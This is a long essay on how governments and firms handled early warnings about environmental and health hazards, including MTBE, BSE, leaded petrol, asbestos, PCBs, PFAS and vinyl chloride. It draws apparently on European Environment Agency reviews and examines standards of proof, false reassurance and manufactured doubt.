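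In late 1995 the Californian city of Santa Monica found MTBE in a drinking-water well, and by the following June it had shut wells that provided 71 per cent of its local supply. The city then had to buy about half its water from elsewhere, at $3.5 million a year. In 1996 the US Geological Survey reported that MTBE was the second most frequently detected of the volatile organic compounds it had tested for in shallow groundwater from eight urban areas.

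University of California researchers advised the state to phase out the petrol additive MTBE and partly blamed the state's use of separate agencies for air, water and land. A federal panel agreed in 1999 that regulators should assess the effects of any major new additive on air, soil and water together. McGarity recommends the same kind of joint assessment and identifies five points at which Congress or the US Environmental Protection Agency could have prevented the crisis or made it much less severe.

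Even MTBE's benefits to air quality were smaller than its supporters had expected. American reviews in 1996 and 1999 found that MTBE and similar additives made little difference to the main exhaust pollutants. A Californian analysis in 1998 valued the air-quality benefits at $14 million to $78 million a year and the cost of treating contaminated water at $340 million to $1.48 billion. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës still consider MTBE a better choice than lead, but there were other alternatives to lead, and nobody seems to have compared them properly with MTBE at the time.

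There were similar problems with other hazards. The European Environment Agency describes how doctors preoccupied with immediate effects shaped the early limits for asbestos and radiation, while research on slow-developing diseases lagged behind. Opponents of tighter benzene rules objected that nobody had shown benzene to cause cancer in animals, although the evidence in people was already clear.

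### How much proof, and for what

A scientist who wrongly accepts a cause misleads other scientists until someone corrects the mistake, but an official who wrongly waits may leave people exposed for decades. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume therefore set out several levels of proof that governments already used for different purposes. In a 2013 chapter for the agency, David Gee extended the scale and gave each level an approximate probability.

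| Level of proof (2001) | Example of its use | Gee's range (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions; a Swedish manufacturer's evidence that a suspected chemical is safe | 90–99% |
| Balance of evidence | Conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1995 and 2001 | 33–65% |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | European Commission policy on the precautionary principle | 33–65% |
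| Scientific suspicion of risk | Swedish regulators' restrictions on a chemical | 10–33% |

Gee also assigns 65 to 90 per cent to strong evidence and 1 to 10 per cent to very weak evidence. His example for the lowest range is household fire insurance, which people buy even though they do not expect a fire.

The percentages are rough. Civil courts generally take the balance of probabilities to mean more than 50 per cent, so a range that starts at 33 per cent is too wide. Gee also lists statistical significance in the top range, which encourages the common mistake of reading the 5 per cent limit as the probability that there is no hazard. The limit refers to how often such a result would occur if there were no hazard.

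Gee's main argument, which does not depend on the numbers, is that the level of evidence required should vary with what is at stake: the harm if a warning is true and nobody acts, the loss if it is false and someone does, who bears each, how useful the product is, and whether people have an alternative. If the losses are known, one can calculate how far to lower the required level. Gee takes the idea of varying the level from the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little damage. Fair evidence could justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked or give up cigarettes and fatty food.

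Confusing the levels can lead to opposite reports of the same result. A study of mobile phones and brain cancer in 13 countries reported suggestions of a higher risk among the heaviest users, but also that possible biases and errors prevented a causal conclusion. On the same day in May 2010, the BBC reported no proof of a cancer risk, while *The Telegraph* reported that half an hour's use a day increased the risk.

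A flexible standard of proof can also be abused, because officials can raise it as easily as lower it. Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were causing serious environmental damage. Britain, which would have had to pay for cutting its own emissions while much of the damage occurred in Scandinavia, did not accept the link until 1985. In New Zealand, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes officials who wanted a national survey of lead in people's blood before deciding on leaded petrol, even though other countries had already acted and local evidence suggested a hazard. The suppliers of the additive supported them, and the Ministry of Energy drew up the first plans for the survey. Officials would find it harder to raise the standard if they had to state, before the results came in, what level of proof they required.

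### The benzene decision

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, set a benzene limit of 1 ppm. Since nobody had identified a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, OSHA reasoned that the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the rule, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*.

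No opinion won a majority. Justice Stevens's leading opinion held that OSHA must first show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that the new limit would reduce it. OSHA had good evidence of leukaemia at high exposures but had not estimated the risk at the existing limit of 10 ppm. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

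The European Environment Agency calls the ruling a "straightjacket" that required layer upon layer of information before regulators could act. Stevens had written that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", that a risk of one in a thousand might well count as significant, and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. As written, this standard is not extreme. The official estimate of the risk of death from leukaemia at 1 ppm is ten times the risk in his example.

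The agency's complaint has some merit, because such an estimate needs records of exposures and deaths that nobody had kept for most substances. OSHA routinely included numerical risk estimates in its later health rules. In 1989 it tried to update its limits for 428 substances in a single rule, but a federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1992, partly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. The old limits, many dating from around 1970, came back into force.

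### More research and more doubt around the Great Lakes

Around the Great Lakes, more research by more kinds of specialist made it harder to act. Biologists started from dying birds, thin eggshells and deformed chicks and looked for the cause, while chemists kept finding new possible causes in the same waters. Gilbertson's *The precautionary principle and early warnings of chemical contamination* lists reports of the pesticides DDT and dieldrin in 1966, then PCBs, then the industrial chemical hexachlorobenzene in 1972 and the pesticide and flame retardant mirex in 1974.

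The European Environment Agency explains that when researchers start with a chemical and look for its effects, each new discipline may discover another kind of harm, which strengthens the case for caution. If they start with a harm and look for its cause, each new discipline may instead add another possible cause, weakening the case against any one chemical. Similarly, when fisheries scientists in Canada built a mathematical model of how fish species interact, the fish became less predictable as the scientists added more biological data.

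In 1978 the United States and Canada agreed that discharges of persistent toxic substances should be virtually eliminated. But during the 1980s, officials began to demand proof of cause before paying for clean-up. Removing and destroying the waste in four big dumps beside the Niagara River would have cost about $1.2 billion over 15 years, and several hundred more dumps were leaking around the Great Lakes. Gilbertson remarks that talk of complexity was convenient for those who did not want to pay. He was hardly neutral, and the complexity was real, but it could still be used as a reason to delay.

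A small group of scientists responded by collecting all the evidence on each kind of injury to identify its most likely cause. A critic objected that this was not precautionary, since it meant waiting until most of the uncertainty was gone. Gilbertson thought firm causal findings gave governments a more defensible reason to act, and that cleaning up could still protect the next generation of children.

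The history of DDT suggests that restricting a suspected chemical can also produce evidence that would be hard to get while exposure continues. The United States and Canada restricted DDT around 1970, while researchers were still arguing about other causes. According to *Contaminant effects on Great Lakes fish-eating birds*, eggshells thickened and breeding improved once levels of DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, had fallen. Cormorants and ring-billed gulls multiplied. Other chemicals were declining too, so the earlier losses cannot all be attributed to DDT, but the thicker eggshells point clearly to DDE.

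The European Environment Agency uses "paralysis by analysis" for a failure to act in time because of too much information or too little political will. The two can be hard to tell apart, since an official who asks for another study may be curious or may be stalling. The Swann committee addressed this in 1969 by stating that its recommendations should not wait for more research. The agency recommends that every assessment likewise state whether action should wait for further research, along with what that research should answer, how long it will take, and who will pay for it.

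### The case for demanding more

Many first findings fail to replicate, and the factory example shows how this can happen without anyone doing bad work. If researchers ran a study of that size on each of 100 suspected hazards, and 10 of the hazards were real and doubled the rate, they would detect about 2 of the 10. Chance would also produce one or two significant excesses among the 90 harmless ones. About four in ten of the reported excesses would therefore be false, and most repeat studies would not confirm them. The problem grows when researchers look at many diseases at once. If they make 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one spurious result is 64 per cent.

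Grandjean lists ten features of research that tend to hide real hazards and three that tend to exaggerate them, including journals' preference for positive results. But these counts don't show which kind of error is more common, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones.

Only some of the early findings on PCBs and children were replicated. Babies whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish from Lake Michigan weighed less at birth, had smaller heads and showed behavioural effects. A later study of mothers who ate fish from Lake Ontario found the same behavioural effects, but not the differences in weight or head size. A regulator who had relied on birth weight would therefore have relied on a finding that the later study did not reproduce.

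Restricting the wrong substance leaves people exposed to the real hazard. Some researchers reported more asthma in Philadelphia and New York after MTBE came into use there, but the University of California review found little evidence for or against a link. If a government had banned MTBE to prevent asthma and something else was responsible, the ban would not have reduced asthma and might have slowed the search for the real cause. Replacements can also carry risks. Manufacturers first replaced asbestos with other fibrous minerals, some of which turned out to pose similar though much smaller risks.

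The European Environment Agency accepts that continuing to restrict the wrong agent is not precautionary, but it also says that governments may keep restricting a suspected agent while the uncertainty lasts. These positions are compatible only if someone decides in advance what evidence would justify lifting the restriction.

A demanding standard of evidence makes the most sense for costly measures that are hard to undo. It makes much less sense for surveys or proper record-keeping, where a mistake wastes only some time and money. Sceptics who want a finding replicated also need someone to run a second study large enough to detect the effect.

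## False reassurance from officials and companies

In several of the European Environment Agency's cases, officials and companies told the public that a product was safe when they could have said that they lacked evidence about the hazard. Such a statement is false reassurance even if the speaker believes it or the product later proves harmless.

Most false reassurances relied on one of four claims: that there was no evidence of harm, although nobody had looked for any; that past harm came from conditions that no longer existed; that controls would keep people away from the hazard; or that research had shown the product was safe, although its maker controlled the research.

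### BSE and the missing experiments

In November 1986 British government vets recognised a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It resembled scrapie, which had long been common in British sheep, and belonged to the same family as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. Cattle were catching it from feed that contained the rendered remains of other animals. There was no evidence that eating sheep with scrapie caused CJD, so the Ministry of Agriculture adopted the comforting theory that BSE was scrapie in a new host. But van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that experiments had already shown that once a strain of scrapie jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which others it would infect.

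For the first year and a half the ministry mostly kept quiet. In December 1986 it put its laboratory scientists under strict confidentiality. The chief vet warned his minister that publicity might produce "hysterical demands" for action and lead other countries to refuse British cattle. Officials chose not to require farmers to report cases, partly because the public might conclude that meat or milk was dangerous. By mid-1988 there had been about 1,200 recorded cases, and farmers had sold most of the sick animals for human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that paying farmers to destroy them would have cost about £1.5 million. Officials had recommended such payments in February 1988, but the minister, John MacGregor, refused because he could not see where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the payments would hurt exports.

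The ministry finally told the Department of Health about BSE in March 1988, because it wanted the Chief Medical Officer's support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on an expert committee, which Sir Richard Southwood chaired. At its first meeting, on 20 June, it demanded that sick cattle stop going into food. It did not recommend removing the brains of apparently healthy cattle, although infected animals carry the agent before they show symptoms. Southwood later said the committee had considered this "a no-goer", since the ministry already found its proposals "pretty revolutionary". He also told the official inquiry that the ministry's top civil servant had hoped the committee's advice would not increase public spending. The civil servant disputed this, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

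The committee reported in February 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers relied on the word "remote" for the next seven years. In July 1989 Southwood wrote privately to a fellow expert about a "moderately high" risk of transmission from injections of cattle serum, not from beef. Farmers Weekly revealed the letter in *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998). Manufacturers kept using cattle serum in vaccines and other medicines until 1991.

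Hardly anyone was doing the research that could have shown whether the reassurance was right. The ministry assumed that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but research on this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they could. The ministry's own theory was that feed infected with scrapie gave cattle BSE, but an experiment to test it did not begin until 1996. A random survey of slaughtered cattle would have been fairly cheap and would have shown roughly how many infected animals people were eating, but the only such survey took place in 1999 and covered only cattle that were already barred from human food. The ministry owned every infected brain and was very reluctant to share samples with senior American scientists. The government kept citing the absence of evidence, which the European Environment Agency calls a classic case of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no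 harm".

In May 1990 a new advisory committee told the government that nobody could justify stating categorically that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the agriculture minister told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". The committee had also written, in a draft paper on beef for the Chief Medical Officer, that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. An official told ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces" of earlier drafts, including that sentence, were gone.

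#### How the reassurance weakened the controls

In November 1989 the government banned cattle brains and certain other offal from human food, after learning that pet food makers and meat companies were about to remove offal from their own products. Officials chose tissues that were easy for slaughterhouses to remove and had little commercial value. They left out the liver, which probably carried lower levels of infection but sold well. In the eighteen months between the Southwood committee's first meeting and the ban, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

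After ministers had said that beef was perfectly safe, they found it awkward to introduce new precautions. Officials knew that meat stripped from carcasses by machine could contain nerve tissue. At a meeting in September 1989 they agreed not to raise this, because admitting it might force them to admit other dangers too. In 1990 the environmental health officers who inspected slaughterhouses suggested that workers cut the meat off a head before opening the skull, so that the brain could not contaminate the meat. This would have cost almost nothing. Ministers were inclined to agree, but a senior official warned that new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands about spinal cords.

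The people enforcing the offal ban also heard the message that beef was safe. When inspectors made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found 48 per cent breaking the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said they had seen the ban as "a bit of window dressing". Ministers defended the safety of beef by pointing to the controls, but their assurances gave slaughterhouses less reason to comply.

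#### The reversal and the deaths

In 1990 domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, began to catch BSE from food. This was strong evidence against the theory that BSE would behave like scrapie. In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in people exceptionally young for the disease. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans.

The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain. The first deaths came in 1995, deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the last was in 2016, according to the surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025). The CJD Foundation (2025), an American patients' charity, counts 233 cases worldwide.

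These numbers are far lower than many people feared. In 1999 one expert thought there might be as few as 100 further cases or as many as a million. Britain had 94 more deaths after 2000. The risk to the average Briton came to roughly one in 320,000, so "remote" was not a bad description. But the government could not have known this in 1990, because it had no good estimate of how many infected animals people had eaten, how much infection it took to cause disease, or how long the disease took to appear.

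The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from the official inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips, concludes that the government did not lie and sincerely believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. It also finds that the ministry did not favour farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the evidence the inquiry collected, and the memos about exports and public spending support their view. The inquiry may well be right that officials were sincere, but the minister claimed a certainty that the government's own advisers had ruled out a month earlier.

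### Harm blamed on old conditions

Doctors and inspectors kept finding harm from asbestos, so the industry could not claim that nobody had found any, but it could blame conditions that factories had since improved. The earliest example of this claim came from Montague Murray, the London doctor whose patient had provided one of the first warnings. He told the government inquiry of 1906 that he had heard factories were now taking trouble over dust, so "the disease is not so likely to occur". The European Environment Agency traces a long line of similar claims from that date.

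These claims were hard to disprove because lung cancer takes decades to appear. A study of workers hired under the dust rules of 1931 would not have shown a clear excess of lung cancer until the mid-1950s, and by then the factories had changed again. Each improvement may have been real, but nobody knew whether it was large enough.

The claim that a process is now safer is sometimes true. Doses from medical X-rays have fallen drastically, so injuries to early radiologists are a poor guide to the danger of an X-ray today, but the dose for the same examination can still vary by a factor of 100 between hospitals. Saying "we have changed the process" shows that an effort was made, but measurements are needed to show that it worked. A modern hospital could measure its doses, and an asbestos manufacturer could have measured the dust and compared rates of illness at different dust levels.

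Sometimes the new conditions only move the harm. Taller chimneys and smokeless fuel helped to end the worst urban smogs of the 1950s. But sulphur from the chimneys travelled further and came down as acid rain in places such as Scandinavia. The success in the cities may have made officials slower to notice this damage.

### Controls that had to work perfectly

In other cases, officials and companies admitted that the substance was dangerous but assumed that it would never reach anyone. When governments restricted PCBs in the early 1970s, they began with open uses such as paint. The PCBs in transformers and capacitors could supposedly do no harm because these uses were "closed".

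A closed system stays closed only while it works and someone maintains it. A transformer with a reassuring-sounding 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year has a 26 per cent chance of leaking at some point in 30 years, and across thousands of such transformers, leaks are practically certain. The estimate also leaves out what happens when owners scrap the equipment. PCBs escaped through accidents, such as the mass poisonings from rice oil in Japan and Taiwan, through poor maintenance, and through illegal dumping that put them in animal feed.

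"Controlled use" was the equivalent argument for asbestos. Its supporters said a ban was unnecessary because workers could handle the material safely if they followed the right procedures. This may be plausible for a factory with trained staff and regular inspections, but it is much less so for a builder who drills into a wall without knowing it contains asbestos. Asbestos had spread from boiler insulation into housing and consumer products, while the rules were still written for factories. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges ruled in 2001 that France could not rely on controlled use to protect workers in real conditions.

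The same assumption appears in many of the agency's other cases. American regulators underestimated how much petrol leaked from storage tanks. Expert committees assessed growth hormones for cattle largely as if farmers would always give the authorised dose in the right place. British officials assumed that slaughterhouses would separate infected offal properly, although workers there knew that many did not. In each case, somebody could have checked before giving the assurance.

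### Leaded petrol and control of the research

After the one-day "trial" of leaded petrol in 1925, the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers and garage workers over a few months. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that slower kinds of poisoning might appear after longer use, and asked for further publicly funded studies. The government did not fund them, so the industry paid for the research, which gave the fuel's makers a great deal to cite. The European Environment Agency says the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol until the 1970s.

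Robert Kehoe, a physician in Cincinnati, led much of this work while he was medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He found lead in people with no unusual exposure, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and argued that the body took in lead naturally and got rid of it. The industry therefore described "normal" levels of lead in the blood as "natural" and safe.

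The argument confuses what is common with what is harmless. If everybody has been exposed, the average level of lead in blood shows how much people usually absorb, but not how much they would have without industry. Even the Mexican villagers were a poor comparison, since they ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe's measurements were real, and industry money did not make them wrong. The problem was that hardly anyone outside the industry could repeat them or choose a better comparison.

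Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had to keep modern lead out of his samples when he used traces of lead to calculate the age of the Earth. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people had before lead smelting began. A year later he told a Senate hearing that health agencies violated their duties when they worked with industries to decide whether the public was in danger.

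Later measurements supported him. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners cut the lead in American petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. Much of the supposedly natural lead had therefore come from petrol. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the experts' warnings. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

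### Organised doubt: tobacco and PFAS

Cigarette companies could not monopolise research in the same way, because university scientists were already publishing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Instead, the companies paid for their own research and emphasised whatever remained uncertain. If a company can persuade people that the question is still open, it does not need to convince them that its product is safe. The agency's 2013 volume notes that the tobacco industry's public relations firms also took over the phrase "sound science" to describe science that supported the industry. More than 40 years passed between the first evidence in the 1940s and effective protection of the public. Makers of lead, asbestos, benzene and beryllium also promoted doubt about the evidence.

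A more recent example is PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals that barely break down in nature. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. *The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines internal documents from the PFAS makers DuPont and 3M that emerged through lawsuits. By 1970 the companies had evidence that one PFAS was highly toxic when inhaled. Around 1980 they learned that two of eight pregnant workers from one production process had had babies with birth defects. Two cases prove little, but they were a good reason to investigate and to warn the other workers. Instead, DuPont soon denied in a memo that it knew of any evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information from the US Environmental Protection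 Agency.

Gaber and her colleagues recognised methods that tobacco companies had used, especially keeping unfavourable results private. They found no sign in these documents that the companies had paid for favourable research, a central part of the tobacco campaign. Lawyers had collected the documents to win a case, so the documents may give a one-sided picture of the companies. They show that some firms behaved this way decades after the asbestos and lead scandals began, but they end in 2006, so they cannot show how firms have behaved since the agency's second volume appeared in 2013.

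Regulation of PFAS remains incomplete. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for several PFAS in drinking water, including 4 parts per trillion for each of the two best studied. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep those two limits, give water suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and withdraw the limits on the others. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting the whole PFAS family, and the European Chemicals Agency's committees planned to finish assessing the proposal in 2026. The European Commission would then have to propose a law.

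### What happened to scientists who warned

Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry and the federal health service. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air, although hardly anyone knew more about the subject. Herbert Needleman fared worse. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. In 1991 two psychologists who had been experts for the defence in a lead pollution case accused him of scientific misconduct. A university hearing cleared him, but he had spent a long time defending himself.

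Officials also shut critics out. The British agriculture ministry kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, the country's main centre for tracking new diseases, out of BSE policy. Wales's chief medical officer recalled that this was because involving it would have looked like an admission that people might be at risk. One ministry official said that outside committees gave public statements credibility, so "the key to it" was who sat on them. In California in the 1930s, agency scientists who warned that fishing fleets were taking too many sardines lost their jobs.

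Companies can also hinder research by restricting access, without attacking the scientists. In 2009, 26 American academics complained that seed companies were obstructing research on genetically modified crops, because nobody could study the seeds without the companies' consent. The companies later allowed somewhat more access.

Bad treatment of a scientist does not show that the scientist's warning is true. The agency chose cases in which the hazard was mostly real, so the persecuted scientists in them were mostly right. People who raise mistaken alarms also lose funding and accuse their critics of serving industry, sometimes with good reason. Attacking scientists who raise alarms is harmful because other scientists notice and may keep their own results to themselves.

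### Why firms and agencies reassure

In the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode examined business motives. In virtually every case from both volumes, companies thought it profitable to go on using the product. Suppose a product earns £10 million a year and has a 30 per cent chance of causing £100 million of harm a year. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, its expected cost is £3 million and it gains by carrying on. The expected harm to everyone is £30 million, three times the profit. Delayed harm strengthens the incentive to carry on, since the managers who decide will probably have retired before anybody sues. Insurance may also cover much of the bill.

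This also helps explain why companies that used a hazardous substance sometimes acted sooner than those that made it. Johnson & Johnson took chlorofluorocarbons out of its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists found the ozone hole. The company could sell the same goods with another propellant, while a maker of chlorofluorocarbons would have lost a product.

Besides money, Le Menestrel and Rode list uncertainty about the science, regulation, company culture and psychology as explanations, and they warn that blaming businesses with hindsight may not be constructive. Few managers like to think that they are poisoning people, and finding fault with a study is easier than accepting that. Tee Guidotti, who wrote about the metal beryllium for the same volume, thinks that fear, denial and the risk of loss quickly lock firms into defending a product. Each public denial makes a later admission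 more embarrassing and more useful to opposing lawyers. He suggests making it easier for firms to change position, perhaps by forgiving some past liabilities or reducing punitive damages. This might make firms more candid, but it would also reduce the financial risk of concealment for the next firm, at victims' expense. Such leniency seems most defensible when a firm reports harm early and voluntarily, and victims' compensation is not reduced.

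Government agencies often have conflicting duties. The British agriculture ministry had to promote farming and also protect people from unsafe food. IRGC (2018), a body that studies how governments manage risk, thinks this conflict probably contributed to the ministry's optimism. Research in 11 European countries found that those where one institution both promoted the industry and protected consumers, such as Ireland, generally took less precaution over BSE than those that divided the work, such as Austria. This suggests that combining the two duties reduced precaution, but Ireland also relied heavily on beef exports, which would have made any Irish ministry cautious about alarming customers. Britain later created a separate Food Standards Agency.

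An agency also has its own record to defend. Once the ministry had allowed sick cattle into food, any new restriction implied that the earlier decision had been wrong. If its advisers recommended only what they thought ministers would accept, ministers could present a political compromise as a scientific conclusion. The Southwood committee seems to have been honest and public-spirited, but it would have served the public better by writing that a ban on cattle brains was scientifically reasonable and leaving ministers to refuse it.

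### When reassurance is justified

When people ask whether something is safe, the right answer is often yes. Needless fear can ruin businesses and harm health, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine. The Times Higher Education article *'Too secret...too late'* asks how culpable British officials would have been if they had caused a collapse in beef sales in the 1980s and BSE had then turned out to be a harmless form of scrapie. They would have faced severe criticism, and farmers would have lost their livelihoods for nothing.

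The officials could have said that nobody knew whether BSE could infect people, that the government thought it unlikely, and that it was removing sick animals and the riskiest tissues as a precaution. Some customers would have stopped buying beef, but Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that such frankness would have made later controls easier to introduce, because no minister would have promised that there was no risk.

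Two American investigations described by the CJD Foundation in 2025 show reassurance done properly. In one, doctors worried that a patient had caught CJD through blood. Investigators found that the patient, who had been reported to have haemophilia, actually had another disorder that doctors do not treat with transfusions. In the other, a patient with probable CJD had once received a cornea transplant, which can transmit the disease, and investigators concluded that the transplant was probably a coincidence. In both cases, investigators took the suspicion seriously, looked for the fact that would settle it, and did not claim more than the evidence supported.

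People outside an organisation can apply much of this standard at the time. They can ask which study supports a claim of safety, whether it was large enough and long enough to detect the harm, and whether independent researchers can see the data. If the claim depends on controls, they can ask how often inspectors find them broken. In 1990 a journalist who asked which experiment had shown that BSE could not infect people would have learned that none had. But the journalist could not have discovered that the government's advisers had privately rejected the minister's claim, which is a reason to publish scientific advice when ministers receive it.

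An honest reassurance can pass all these checks and still turn out wrong, so the speaker should also state what would change their mind. If the ministry had stated in 1988 that its confidence depended on BSE behaving like scrapie, it would have had to reconsider when cats fell ill in 1990. After 1996 the advisory committee worked more openly. When it considered the risk from beef sold on the bone, it set out the likely consequences of several options and identified the decisions that ministers would have to make themselves.

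## Why some hazards were acted on sooner

Governments sometimes acted within months. The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume names three products for which four to seven cases of rare cancer or lost fertility were enough to bring prompt regulation: the pregnancy drug DES, vinyl chloride (the gas used to make PVC plastic), and the pesticide DBCP. For all three, though, the first published evidence was more than a decade old by the time anyone acted.

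### A handful of patients

The failed DES trials of 1953 also showed that the drug was harmful, according to the European Environment Agency. Doctors seem to have missed this, and use of the drug declined only gradually. In 1971 doctors in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later that year, the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to use DES in pregnancy.

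The response came within months of the cancer report, but 18 years after trials found that the drug did not work. It is fair to count from the trials even though nobody foresaw cancer in the patients' daughters, because a drug that does not work cannot justify even a small risk.

The record for vinyl chloride is unusually full because lawsuits later made the companies' letters public. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, traces the first published sign of lasting harm to 1949, when Soviet scientists reported liver inflammation in 15 of 48 workers. An American trade association nevertheless set a workplace limit of 500 ppm in 1954, relying on one guinea pig study from the 1930s. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote privately that this concentration would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. In 1964 John Creech, a physician for the chemical company B. F.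 Goodrich, found four workers with a painful disease that destroys finger bones. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for the disease there "as quietly as possible".

By late 1972 Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, had found tumours in animals that breathed vinyl chloride at 250 ppm, half the permitted level. European manufacturers had helped to pay for his work, and they and the American companies signed an agreement to keep the results confidential. In January 1974 Goodrich told the US government that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that killed about two dozen Americans a year. Creech had found four such deaths. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, held a hearing in February and cut the limit to 50 ppm in April. It cut the limit again, to 1 ppm, after Maltoni reported cancer in rats that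 breathed 50 ppm. Falk and Steenland (1998), in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, describe how this rapid chain of events changed the gas's reputation from relatively innocuous to deadly.

DBCP kills the tiny worms that attack pineapples and bananas. This account of its history comes from *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility*, by Bingham and Monforton. Eula Bingham ran OSHA at the time, so she is partly describing her own decisions. By 1958 Shell and Dow both had evidence that DBCP damaged the testicles of rats, and in Shell's tests 20 ppm made every male sterile. Industry toxicologists published their data in 1961. The label warned against breathing the vapour but did not mention fertility.

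In 1977 several workers at a Californian factory that handled the pesticide DBCP told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven men, and all seven were sterile. Government investigators then examined 13 production workers and found that nine had no sperm and four had very little, although the air contained less DBCP than the recommended limit of 1 ppm. The union had contacted Eula Bingham, the head of OSHA, in July, and OSHA issued an emergency limit on 9 September. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended distribution of the pesticide the same month.

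### Why a rare injury is easy to trace

Suppose 500 people worked at the Louisville plant during the six years in which the four deaths occurred. Angiosarcoma killed about 24 of some 210 million Americans a year, and at that rate about 0.0003 deaths would be expected in the plant over the six years. Even one death would occur by chance in only about one such factory in 3,000, and four deaths by chance are practically impossible.

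Four extra cases of a common cancer would have been much easier to miss. If researchers normally expect 2 cases in a factory and need 6 to report an excess, a hazard that adds an average of 4 cases will go unreported about 45 per cent of the time. Even if they did report an excess, people could still argue that smoking had caused it.

The Spectator (1974) reported that British researchers studying workers at a large PVC plant for the government at first found no increase in any cancer. They knew what to look for only after Maltoni's animals, which had been exposed to vinyl chloride, developed angiosarcoma. The magazine considered it lucky that the tumour was a rare one. Charlie Clutterbuck, a British scientist who worked with trade unions on the issue, makes the same point in a personal account published with the chapter by Soffritti and colleagues. If vinyl chloride had caused lung cancer,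 he writes, "We may not know even today".

An industry-commissioned American study shows how an average can hide a hazard. It found that vinyl workers died at only 75 per cent of the rate for all American men. But workers are healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and the study left out about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. When the investigator Joseph Wagoner counted only people with more than 15 years of exposure, he found 57 per cent more cancer deaths than expected.

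The loss of fertility among the DBCP workers was less distinctive, since many men have low sperm counts for other reasons. But it affected all seven men first tested, could be detected with a simple test, and did not take decades to appear.

For both vinyl chloride and DBCP, animal experiments had already pointed to the injury that later appeared in people. The human cases therefore added little to what company toxicologists knew, but workers, journalists and regulators learned a great deal from them, and they were much harder to dismiss than results from rats.

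A distinctive injury can also narrow people's attention. Soffritti and colleagues complain that later assessments reduced the danger of vinyl chloride to a few dozen angiosarcomas and gave too little weight to other cancers. They are partly right. In 2008 the International Agency for Research on Cancer accepted that the gas also causes the most common form of liver cancer, but it did not find strong evidence that it causes brain cancer.

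### Victims with influence

Britain and the United States had the same evidence on vinyl chloride but reached different limits. The main American chemical workers' union, which had already been on strike over health and safety, demanded that no vinyl chloride be detectable in the air, and the American limit became 1 ppm. In Britain, Clutterbuck recalls, none of the three main unions involved had its own health and safety officer. The medical adviser to the Trades Union Congress thought workers should be told that the risk was small and that they had to live with it. A committee of unions, employers and government recommended working to 25 ppm.

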